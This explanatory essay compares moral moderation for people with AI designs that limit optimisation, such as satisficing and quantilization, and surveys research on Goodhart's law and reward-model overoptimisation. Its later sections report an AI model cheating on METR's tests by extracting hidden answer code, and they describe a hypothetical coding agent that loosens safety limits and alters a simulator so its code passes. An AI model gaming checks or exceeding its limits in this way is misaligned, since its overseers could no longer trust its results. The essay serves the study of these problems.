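# Moderation, satisficing and pluralism as remedies for people and AI systems that pursue an imperfect value

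## The shared problem and the two sets of remedies

People who try to do as much good as possible and AI systems that pursue a numerical objective share a problem. The value they pursue rarely includes everything that matters, and pursuing it to the limit can destroy what it leaves out. Philosophers and philanthropists have developed remedies for people: moderation, respect for ordinary moral rules, support for several outlooks at once, and doubt about one's own moral theory. AI researchers have proposed similar restraints for machines, under technical names such as satisficing and quantilization.

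Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, helped to found effective altruism, a movement of people who look for the most effective ways to help others. In February 2023, three months after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, he gave the opening address at one of the movement's conferences. He argued that someone who optimises only for total happiness will, at the extreme, give up a great deal of everything else for a little more happiness. He added that things could go wrong for the same reason if an AI truly maximised its reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour. He made the comparison again later that year in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, and traced the danger to an objective that omits something that matters or has the wrong balance between its parts. He advised easing off the maximising a little, whether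 the maximiser is a machine, a friend or oneself.

Ord took the phrase "maximization is perilous" from *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published in September 2022. Karnofsky worried that effective altruists maximise something they disagree about and cannot reliably define or measure. He drew a weaker comparison to AI than Ord did, writing that his idea "vaguely echoes" some concerns about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

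Whether the two arguments are the same or only similar matters in practice, because people have lived with promises, rules of thumb and "good enough" for a very long time, while the AI designs have almost no track record. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long survey of safety methods, notes that researchers have not tried most of the designs for limiting optimisation in frontier systems. The human experience is evidence for the AI designs only if the remedies work for the same reasons in both cases, and they may not, since two optimisers can face the same danger but need different remedies.

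### The terms

An *optimiser* is a person, organisation or AI system that searches for options that score well on some value. A hospital manager who compares staff rotas to find one that shortens the queue is an optimiser, and so is an AI system that compares trades by expected profit. A *maximiser* is an optimiser that always takes the option with the highest score. The manager becomes a maximiser if she adopts whichever rota gives the shortest queue, regardless of its other effects on the wards. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of work by Jessica Taylor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a maximiser with the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. Most of the remedies still let an optimiser search for high-scoring options, but stop it from always taking the one with the highest score.

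The *true value* is everything that matters in the case at hand, whether or not anyone can state or measure it. In the hospital, it includes both short waits and good care. The owners of the trading system want profit, but also a market that still works the next morning, even if they never thought to write that down. A *proxy* is the simpler measure or theory that the optimiser pursues instead, such as minutes in the waiting room or the account balance. A proxy can serve well for a long time. Ord grants that a target for waiting times works fairly well at first, before the hospital starts to sacrifice care to meet it. *Proxy failure*, also known as Goodhart's law, occurs when further pursuit of the proxy lowers the true value. A moral theory can also be a proxy. Someone who acts on the view that only happiness counts is in the manager's position if other things count too, so the human and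 AI problems have the same form.

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely the optimiser searches for a high score. Ord's everyday example is a runner. At first, more training brings better times, better health and a new purpose. But a runner who will give up anything for a faster time may get it and lose relationships and a career. An AI example is a coding agent that writes both a program and the tests its trainers will use to judge that program. Under light pressure it writes a program that works, but under heavier pressure it may discover that easy tests earn the same reward with less work.

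*Credence* is degree of belief, from 0 to 1. A person might have a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, and divide the other 0.4 among rival theories. A household robot told to "clear the desk" might have a credence of 0.9 that its owner wants the papers stacked and 0.1 that its owner wants them thrown away.

*Expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a donor must choose between a programme that will certainly save two lives and one with a 0.3 chance of saving ten. The first has an expected value of two lives and the second three. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an AI chooses between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble is worth $50 in expectation, so an AI that maximises expected money would take it. Forethought argues for training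 AIs that would take the $40 instead. AI researchers usually speak of *expected utility*, where utility is the numerical score the system gives an outcome.

Expected value is a rule for choosing, but it describes people's actual choices poorly. *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems* observes that people often do not act as expected utility maximisers and that most are at least moderately averse to risk. But AI theorists commonly use the expected utility maximiser as their model of an ideal agent. The remedies for AI systems therefore start with a theoretical maximiser and take something away from it, while the remedies for people are mostly moral advice to those who were never maximisers, warning them against becoming so.

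### Four pairs of remedies

| Advice to people | Design for AI systems | Common idea |
|---|---|---|
| Settling for enough | Satisficing agents | Accept an option that reaches a set level |
| Common-sense morality | Quantilization | Stay close to ordinary conduct |
| Worldview diversification | Several objectives | Serve more than one value |
| Moral uncertainty | Value uncertainty | Allow that the value pursued may be the wrong one |

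Satisficing, which means accepting an option that reaches a set level instead of looking for the best, is the remedy closest to what Ord recommends. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours suggested that effective altruists replace "doing the most good" with "do most of the good that you can", and Ord liked the suggestion but thought the marketing needed work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines a satisficing agent as one that takes the first action whose value exceeds some threshold. Some researchers want to go further. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* explores agents that have no utility function at all, on the grounds that even the milder designs still rely on one.

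Common-sense morality consists of the rules that most people accept before they have any theory, such as keeping promises and telling the truth. Its AI counterpart is the *quantilizer*, an agent that takes options from a trusted *base distribution*, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction. The base distribution describes ordinary behaviour and how often each kind occurs. If it reflects what a human would be likely to do, then, in MIRI's account, the agent behaves like a compromise between a human and a maximiser. MIRI also presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, so one AI design can be the counterpart of two pieces of human advice.

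*Worldview diversification* means dividing resources among several plausible sets of moral and practical assumptions instead of committing them all to the most plausible one. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) set out the idea for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's current version, also titled *Worldview Diversification*, names four worldviews, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and extending moral concern to animals. An AI system can likewise have several objectives. The agent in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has five, including deference to humans, truthfulness and low impact on the world, with the reward for its task ranked last.

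The two arrangements are less alike than they appear in the table, though both involve more than one value. A funder who divides a budget gives every worldview something, whereas the five objectives are ranked in strict order of priority, so no gain on the task can make up for a loss of truthfulness.

*Moral uncertainty* is a person's uncertainty about which moral theory or value is right. *Value uncertainty* is an AI system's uncertainty about the objective it is meant to serve. Eckersley connects work on the two in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. Ethicists have proved that certain seemingly reasonable demands on a theory of value cannot all be met together, and Eckersley applies these results to AI systems whose objectives are independent and cannot be reduced to one another. He concludes that such a system should not have a utility function.

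### A test for the pairs

Two remedies work for the same reason if they address the same fault, rely on the same assumption and require the same kind of sacrifice. The fault is what would go wrong without the remedy. The assumption is what must be true of the optimiser or its surroundings for the remedy to help. The sacrifice is what the optimiser gives up, including when the proxy was sound.

Satisficing shows that remedies can share a name without addressing the same problem. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses the term as Herbert Simon, who coined it, did. In this sense, real agents, human or artificial, settle for good enough because their information, computing power and time are limited. The problem here is the time and effort that searching takes. A shopper who buys the first decent coat saves an afternoon, but she would have no reason to stop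 early if she could compare every coat in the city in a second.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes satisficing as a remedy for a different problem, reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its trainers wanted. A satisficer meant to prevent reward hacking should stop early even when further search takes no extra time or computation, because searching further is how it would find a hack.

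The two cases also rest on different assumptions. The shopper's approach works if decent coats are common enough that she will find one soon. The safety argument assumes that the desired behaviour is easier to find than the hack, which its proponents offer as an intuition, not a fact. The shopper gives up a slightly better coat but saves her afternoon. According to the survey, the AI version would probably perform significantly worse, because the restriction applies to all of the agent's planning and not only to the dangerous part, and the method is unlikely to be worth that loss.

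The human side of a pair can also contain more than one fault. Ord gives two reasons for moderation. Someone who has some credence in other values may be wrong that only happiness matters, and should allow for that. But he gives the same advice to someone who is certain that only happiness matters, because that person still has to work with people who disagree, and pursuing the last bit of happiness at the expense of what they care about would be uncooperative. An AI design that represents doubt about its objective addresses the first reason but may not address the second.

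Both remedies in a pair may be good even if the pair fails the test. But a designer can then infer little about how well the machine remedy will work from the success of the human one.

### Where people and AI systems differ

Three differences could break the parallel between people and AI systems. The first is the breadth of search. A manager considers a handful of rotas, and many of the worst options never occur to her, or disgust her when they do. Some of this restraint is purely social. A commenter on *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* thought that Karnofsky had misjudged the pressures on effective altruists. In the commenter's view, they mostly feel pulled towards moderation because they want other people to like them, grew up with mainstream ethics, and would like a normal life. An AI system may have none of these restraints, and it can examine far more options.

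Different failures appear at different levels of optimisation pressure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law and suggests that they appear roughly in sequence as optimisation becomes more powerful. If so, a remedy that people have long used may have been tested only against the milder forms. A runner who has overdone it can usually rest, but an AI designer cannot rely on raising the pressure until trouble starts and then stepping back. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that losing control of a capable AI system would be irreversible.

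Another difference is that an AI system can run as many copies. A thousand hospital managers have somewhat different ideas of a good hospital, so their mistakes partly offset one another, but a thousand copies of one AI system share a proxy and will tend to make the same mistake. Wiblin, who conducted the Ord interview, writes in the introduction to a later one, with the philosopher Will MacAskill, that the character of AI systems could ultimately become "the personality of most of the world's workforce". If a remedy leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disastrous decision, that may be tolerable in one person who faces the decision once, but it means about a thousand disasters across a million copies that each face it once. A community can also be pluralist as a whole when each person in it is one-sided, whereas a population of identical systems is only as pluralist as each of its members.

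The last difference is whether someone else knows the intended value. The owners of the trading system know that they do not want a crash, and would say so if asked. This makes *deference* possible, which means letting another party approve, correct or stop one's action. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes training in which a trusted overseer rates an agent's plans, and points out that human developers can often recognise useful test cases they would not have thought of themselves. A person in doubt about ethics can ask for advice, but nobody they ask will know the answer. One reason Coefficient Giving gives for dividing its money is that there is plausibly no neutral way to decide who is right when people disagree about values.

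The contrast is probably one of degree. The trading system's owners know they don't want a crash, but they may be as unsure as any philosopher about harder questions, such as how much risk to strangers a profit can justify, and Eckersley's argument suggests that no single formula would settle them. Even an overseer who knows exactly what she wants may be supervising a system that pursues something slightly different. *Take Goodhart Seriously* points out that errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation keep trained models from satisfying their objectives perfectly, however well those objectives are specified.

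## Finding out why pursuing a value harder can make things worse

An optimiser can do worse by trying harder for at least four reasons, and they call for different remedies. The proxy may leave out something that matters. The highest-scoring options may have been scored too high by mistake. The proxy may match the true value among ordinary options but not among extreme ones. Or the optimiser may pursue exactly what it intends to and come into conflict with others who value something else. Better measurement, for example, protects a donor against mistaken scores but doesn't help if the donor's measure ignores half of what matters.

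Ord drew the general pattern as a graph in his 2023 address. The horizontal axis shows how much optimisation pressure someone applies in pursuing total happiness, and the vertical axis shows how good the outcome is. A gold curve shows the outcomes judged by total happiness alone, and it rises all the way, perhaps with diminishing returns. A red curve shows the same outcomes judged by a value system in which happiness matters along with other things. It rises at first, then turns down near full optimisation. A grey curve, for another value system, also turns down.

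Every curve shows the same behaviour by the optimiser, judged by a different standard. Someone watching the gold curve therefore gets no warning when the red one turns. Ord drew the curves without data, to illustrate an argument, and they don't establish where the turn comes or whether it has to come at all.

### Values left out of the proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which pursuing an imperfect value harder eventually makes things worse. In its model, the world is described by a set of features, and a person values all of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another, and no feature can fall below a set minimum. A robot receives a proxy that counts only some of the features, and it changes the world step by step to raise the proxy.

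They prove that if this process settles, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its floor. Suppose one of the missing features were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so it was not yet at its maximum.

The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the proxy keeps rising with every increase in the features it counts, so the argument would fail for a proxy that stopped rewarding happiness above a certain level. The second is that the features compete for resources. If rested nurses shorten a hospital's queue, a manager who cares only about the queue still has a reason to let them rest, at least up to a point.

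Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than wellbeing, so the designers put those two in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true value rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens with any other pair. If no feature can fall below zero, the best arrangement sets each feature to 5, for a true value of 20. Maximizing the proxy instead sets its two features to about 7.1 and the other two to zero, for a true value of about 14.1.

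The philosopher Sven Neth gives an even smaller example in *Against Proxy Optimization*, with two goods, happiness x and beauty y. The true value is x + y, but the proxy counts only x. Neither good can fall below 0, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of a good uses twice as much of the resources as the one before.

The true value is highest when the resources are divided equally. Then 2ˣ and 2ʸ are both 10, x and y are both about 3.32, and the true value is about 6.64. A maximiser of x lets beauty fall to 0, which leaves 19 for happiness, so x reaches about 4.25. The true value is also about 4.25, because beauty adds nothing.

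The table shows an optimiser that starts from (3, 3) with some resources unused. It first uses these to increase happiness and then begins to give up beauty. Other routes are possible, because the model does not fix the order of the steps.

| Happiness x | Beauty y | True value x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.10 | 1.51 | 5.61 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
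| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

These numbers illustrate Ord's red curve. Happiness rises from the first row to the last, but beauty falls by two units as happiness gains its final 0.25, so the optimiser loses 1.75 overall. If it starts from (2, 2) instead, worth 4, it ends at the same place with a gain of 0.25, though it may pass through (4, 2), worth 6, on the way.

A missing feature that ends at its floor does not always leave the world worse than before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition, which Neth calls *Compactness*. It requires that, for any level of true value, the set of states that reach that level within the resource limit, ignoring the floors, is closed and bounded. Roughly, nobody can keep trading one good for another forever without breaking the limit or dropping below the chosen level. Under this condition, maximising any incomplete proxy pushes true value below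 any given level if the floor of some missing feature is low enough. In the two-goods example, if beauty could fall to −10, the maximiser would take it there to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and the true value would drop to −5.68.

Neth considers Compactness both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees a loss only if the floors are low. The two-goods example satisfies it, yet the optimiser that starts from (2, 2) ends up better off, because beauty cannot fall below 0. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every true value that has a lower limit. Neth rescales x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of the options. The best point is still (3.32, 3.32) and the maximiser of x still ends in the corner, but Compactness now fails.

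He proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state where true value is highest, at least one missing feature is above its floor. When it holds, maximising the proxy can never reach the best state, because it takes all the missing features to their floors. The two-goods example meets this condition because its best point contains 3.32 units of beauty.

*Actual Balance* holds if some feature missing from the proxy is now above its floor, and the present state is better than every possible state in which that feature is at its floor. When it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were. The condition holds at (3, 3), because that state is worth 6 and no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), because that state is worth only 4.

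Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. Its plausibility varies by case, since an optimiser has more to lose where things already go fairly well. Waiting time is a more dangerous target in a well-run hospital than in one where patients die in the queue. The condition also concerns only the end of the process and gives no rate of decline, so a manager cannot use it to predict whether the harm will come next month or in twenty years.

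Neth also distinguishes two kinds of loss. The ideal loss is how far the result falls short of the best possible state, about 2.40 in the example. The actual loss is how far the result falls short of the starting point. It is 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, when starting from (2, 2). Discovering and pursuing the full value would be better than maximising happiness alone, the proxy, if it meant giving up less than the ideal loss.

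It is often impossible to specify a value that leaves nothing out, and Neth describes this as a dilemma. A value broad enough to include everything that matters is too complicated to write down and use, while one narrow enough to use is open to proxy failure. Decision theory doesn't resolve the dilemma. An agent whose preferences meet certain standards of consistency behaves as if it maximised some utility function, and nobody has to write that function down, but consistency places no limit on what the function rewards. As Neth points out, an AI system could be perfectly consistent and still kill everyone. Using several proxies helps only if together they cover what matters, and Neth's own proposal, to stop when things get worse, requires someone who can tell when that is happening.

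### High scores that are mistakes

Even a proxy that counts everything that matters can mislead, because every measurement has some error. An optimiser that picks the option with the highest score tends to pick one whose score overstates its value. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in 2006.

Suppose a donor can fund a well-studied programme that she knows is worth 11. She can also look at speculative programmes. Each of these is worth 10, but her estimate is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. Her estimates are right on average, and she funds whichever programme she estimates is worth the most.

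If she looks at no speculative programmes, she funds the programme worth 11. If she looks at one, she has an even chance of seeing a score of 13 and choosing it, so her choice is worth 10.5 on average. If she looks at two, the chance of at least one 13 is three in four, and the average falls to 10.25. If she looks at ten, she will almost certainly see a 13, and the average is barely above 10. Over the same range, the expected score of her choice rises from 11 to almost 13, so a wider search makes her choice look better even though it is worth less on average.

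This donor doesn't need moderation if she knows how large her errors are, because she can discount the scores to correct for them. A 13 from a speculative programme then counts as 10, the well-studied programme ranks first, and she can safely keep choosing the highest adjusted score. *Embedded Agency* treats this as probably the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian reasoning makes the correction by combining a new measurement with prior knowledge. In practice, it is hard to know how large the errors are, particularly the rare and enormous ones.

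El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Long tails favour the harmful form. A record of small errors therefore gives limited assurance about searching a much larger set of options, where rare large errors are more likely to turn up.

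### Extreme options

More careful measurement may not help when the relation between proxy and true value changes. A person who walks 8,000 steps a day is usually healthier than one who walks 2,000, and a good study could establish this with little error, but it would not show what happens at 80,000. *Embedded Agency* compares this kind of difference to the one between interpolation, which fills gaps within the range of the evidence, and extrapolation, which goes beyond that range. Hard optimisation requires extrapolation, and the change in the relation is difficult to anticipate because it can be abrupt.

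Optimising a proxy is dangerous when its errors are small on the options people have checked but large on some they have not. An error that is small everywhere does limited harm, however hard the optimiser searches. If the proxy never differs from the true value by more than e on any available option, the option with the highest proxy score is at most 2e worse than the best one, since the proxy can overrate the first by e and underrate the second by e. In the two-goods example, a proxy that counts beauty double, x + 2y, leads to about (2.74, 3.74), which is worth 6.47, only 0.17 below the best. Leaving beauty out loses 2.40.

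An error that looks small can also grow through repetition. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal, useful only as a means, or go on to a final goal with a large reward. After reaching the final goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate goal, an agent that maximises its average reward will stay there, because it can collect that reward at every step. Someone saving for retirement who comes to enjoy the growing balance a little for its own sake could put off retiring in the same way.

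Manheim and Garrabrant's four types of Goodhart's law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises, overlap with these faults without matching them exactly:

- *Regressional*: the proxy differs somewhat from the goal, and selecting on the proxy also selects for the difference. The optimiser's curse belongs here.
- *Extremal*: the relation between proxy and goal is different at the extremes.
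- *Causal*: the proxy does not cause the goal, so raising it may leave the goal unchanged. Children from homes with many books may do well at school, but delivering books to every home may not improve anyone's results.
- *Adversarial*: other agents game the proxy.

The list has no separate type for values that a proxy leaves out, but leaving them out can produce the extremal type. Neth suggests that correlations disappear under optimisation pressure because the optimiser takes resources away from whatever the proxy omits. Conflict between people with different values is not on the list either, because Goodhart's law concerns measures that fail the people who rely on them, and two people can come into conflict even when neither relies on such a measure.

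### Conflict with people who hold different values

Suppose someone in the two-goods example cares only about happiness, and is right about her own values. For her, (4.25, 0) is the best possible result and no proxy has failed, but it is the worst possible result for a neighbour who cares only about beauty. If they agree on (3.32, 3.32), she gives up 0.93 of happiness and the neighbour gains 3.32 of beauty. Neth uses this kind of bargaining to support Minimal Balance. If the features were parties dividing up fixed resources, a good bargain would give something to at least one of the features left out of the proxy.

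Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, doubts the common assumption that such conflicts would shrink if everyone thought harder about what they value. He begins with an argument about machines from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile, so a future shaped by slightly wrong values could be worth almost nothing. A future that kept everything people care about except their dislike of boredom, for example, might consist of one excellent experience repeated for ever.

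The extremal form of Goodhart's law is the best formal support Carlsmith has found for the idea that pursuing an imperfect value harder can make things worse. Two sets of values may agree over a limited range of options but disagree over the far larger range that extreme optimisation searches. The best option by one set may then be no better than a random option by the other.

Carlsmith points out that this argument should apply between people as well, since it isn't specific to machines and sets no minimum size for the difference in values. Some of his friends would be content with repeated bliss, or with life inside a machine that simulates wonderful experiences. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would destroy nearly everything of value if they had unlimited power to act on those views. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have much in common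 with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. But taken to the extreme, the first theory leads to a universe full of bliss and the second to an empty one. Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and separate further out.

Reflection might make people's values converge again, but Carlsmith regards this as a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Events can prove a false belief about the world wrong, but they don't correct values in the same way. Yudkowsky uses this point to explain why an AI system that behaves well in training might reason its way to alien goals, and Carlsmith asks which part of the explanation fails to apply to people. Human motives also conflict, and the values a person ends up with may depend on which conflicts she happens to resolve first. Her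 values may also change after she reads a book or falls in love. Even if she worked out exactly what she would value on reflection, maximising those values would not be safe from anyone else's point of view, and perhaps not from her later self's.

He writes that the argument for fragility is not airtight and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the agreement breaks down. He thinks that a great many people, given unlimited power, would produce a future far better than a worthless one. If the differences between people turn out to be harmless at the extremes, some differences between people and AI systems may be too. The bound in terms of e shows the same gap in the argument, because similar values endanger each other only if they differ greatly somewhere within reach.

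Carlsmith also points out that the argument assumes unlimited power. People with different values have managed to live together partly through checks and balances, so they haven't had to find out what any one of them would do as a dictator. A better proxy for one person's values does nothing to preserve those checks. But a balance of power isn't enough by itself, because a world divided among many agents could still be terrible for people if none of those agents cared about them.

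### Evidence from AI systems

Experiments on language models have produced curves much like Ord's. The best-known are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. To see what happens when this training goes too far, Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against a proxy, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

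They measured pressure by how far the language model's answers had moved from those it gave at the start, using a standard measure called KL divergence. The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the divergence, a curve of this form fits the gain in gold score:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. While d is small, the gain grows almost in proportion to it. As d increases, the term with β slows this growth and then reverses it. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). The first value is about 37 per cent of the second, or about 14 per cent when measured in the divergence itself, which is d squared. With α = 2 and β = 1, chosen only for illustration, the gain peaks at a divergence of about 7.4, and at about 55 the language model is no better than it was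 at the start.

Gao and colleagues compared two ways of optimising for the proxy. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence from the starting model than best-of-n did, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. In the reinforcement learning runs, a penalty for divergence raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but overshot by about as much.

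The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The same formula fitted the results, with half the typical error of a simple quadratic curve. The paper also tested a correction for length, a simple feature that such training can exploit, but this did not relieve the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. This suggests that fixing one known flaw in a proxy can leave the larger problem in place.

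More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much pressure a given amount of data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. The gain over the starting model grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed. This formula explained between 97 and 99 per cent of the variation in their results. It implies that extra pressure helps only until K reaches about log M, and after that only more data can help. The benefit of more data also grows slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the possible gain by about 41 per cent.

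Aouad and colleagues compare the whole process to choosing among random quantities using noisy comparisons, which is close to the donor's position in the optimiser's curse. Their theorem puts an upper limit on the gain, but does not by itself predict a fall.

These experiments are mainly relevant to mistaken scores and extreme options. The proxy learns from the gold model's judgements and goes wrong because the data is limited or the proxy is small, not because the experimenters deliberately left a value out. The experiments also cannot show what the gold model itself leaves out. A language model with a perfect gold score might still neglect something people care about.

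Outside such set-ups, nobody has a gold score, and even measuring an AI system's ability can become difficult. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. But the model often cheated, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

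| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, but they show how far a score can diverge from what it should measure when a capable system looks for ways to score well. They do not trace a curve like Gao's, because METR counted one model's results in three ways rather than testing the model under different amounts of pressure. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

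### What has been proved about catastrophe

The cheating that METR found was confined to tests. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when the same kind of behaviour would be disastrous. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about. In their setup, a designer gives the agent a fixed proxy of this kind, and the agent learns how its environment works and then takes the actions with the highest expected proxy score.

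Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best result an agent can be expected to achieve if it knows nothing about its environment or the designer's values. For example, a robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the expected result when a highly capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's. In the cases that concern them, this second result is far worse, because the agent may rearrange the world to suit its goal. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two baselines.

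Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's values that a proxy must contain if a capable agent is to stay above the threshold. Let t be the threshold, let b be a figure slightly above the result of pursuing an unrelated goal, and let p be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the possible environments and taken for the easiest outcome. The proxy must then contain at least this many bits:

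(1/p) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

The part in square brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because any one safe outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to identify many of them.

The theorem does not prove that the required number is always enormous. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, b is 0.01, and p is one in a million. The part in brackets is then about 2.3, so the lower bound for the proxy is about 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a safe plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that a safe objective would need a prohibitive amount of information depends on estimates like these as well as on the proof.

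The theorem also rests on two strong assumptions. The designer's values must be statistically independent of what the agent can bring about, and the value of each outcome must be independent of the value of every other, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the second assumption as a limitation, and they extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, where the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. Human values are probably more regular than that, and the more an agent can infer from one case about others, the less a designer has to specify.

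In their energy grid example, a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew of them, but it could not list every such trick in advance.

A further theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker pressure. The agent balances raising its proxy score against staying close to the best courses of action available without any knowledge. However little information the proxy is allowed to contain, some combination of proxy and level of pressure lets the agent do better than the harmless baseline. The theorem requires only that some of those uninformed courses of action may turn out better than others. It proves that a suitable level exists but does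 not show a designer how to find it.

The theorems do not cover an agent whose objective changes as it learns more about what people want. They also do not settle what happens with systems that developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further learning, as is common today. Such a system does not explicitly maximise an outcome-based objective after deployment, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did. Marklund and colleagues leave both cases to future work.

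## Deciding how much is enough: satisficing and stopping early

An optimiser that can't calculate how much optimisation is safe can still cap the score it aims for, as a satisficer does, or limit its search or training so that it stops before further gains in the score become harmful. People do both without thinking of them as techniques, and AI researchers have built versions of each.

### Good enough for people

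Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, set out the idea of satisficing in two papers, in 1955 and 1956. Economists of the time usually described a rational person as someone who knows every option, works out where each one leads and picks the best. Simon objected that nobody has the information or the computing power for this. In his 1955 model, a person sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, considers options one after another, and takes the first satisfactory one. Someone selling a house, for example, settles on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it. The standard for what is satisfactory rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so the search usually ends.

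The 1956 paper examines how little an animal needs to know to survive. The animal wanders, sees a short distance ahead, and heads for food when it sees some. Suppose it sees 1,000 new places at each move, one place in 10,000 has food, and it can make 100 moves before it starves. The chance that it sees no food in time is 0.9999 to the power of 100,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so it can do very well without ever comparing two meals. But if only one place in ten million had food, it would starve about 99 times in 100, so satisficing works for it only where acceptable options are common enough.

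Michael Slote turned this into a moral theory in *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984). Consequentialists judge an act by its outcome, and most hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Slote argued that an act can be right if its outcome is good enough. In one of his examples, a poor family's car breaks down outside a hotel, and the manager gives them the first free cabin on his list that is large enough and in good repair. Simon's house seller stops because waiting for more offers has a cost, but Slote allows people to stop at good enough even when they know of something better.

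Ord argues for moderation using a choice between saving 1, 99 or 100 lives. If only the best act is right, then saving 1 person and saving 99 are both wrong, even though saving 1 leaves 98 more people to die. Ord prefers the aim of doing most of the good one can, which puts the important line between saving 1 and saving 99.

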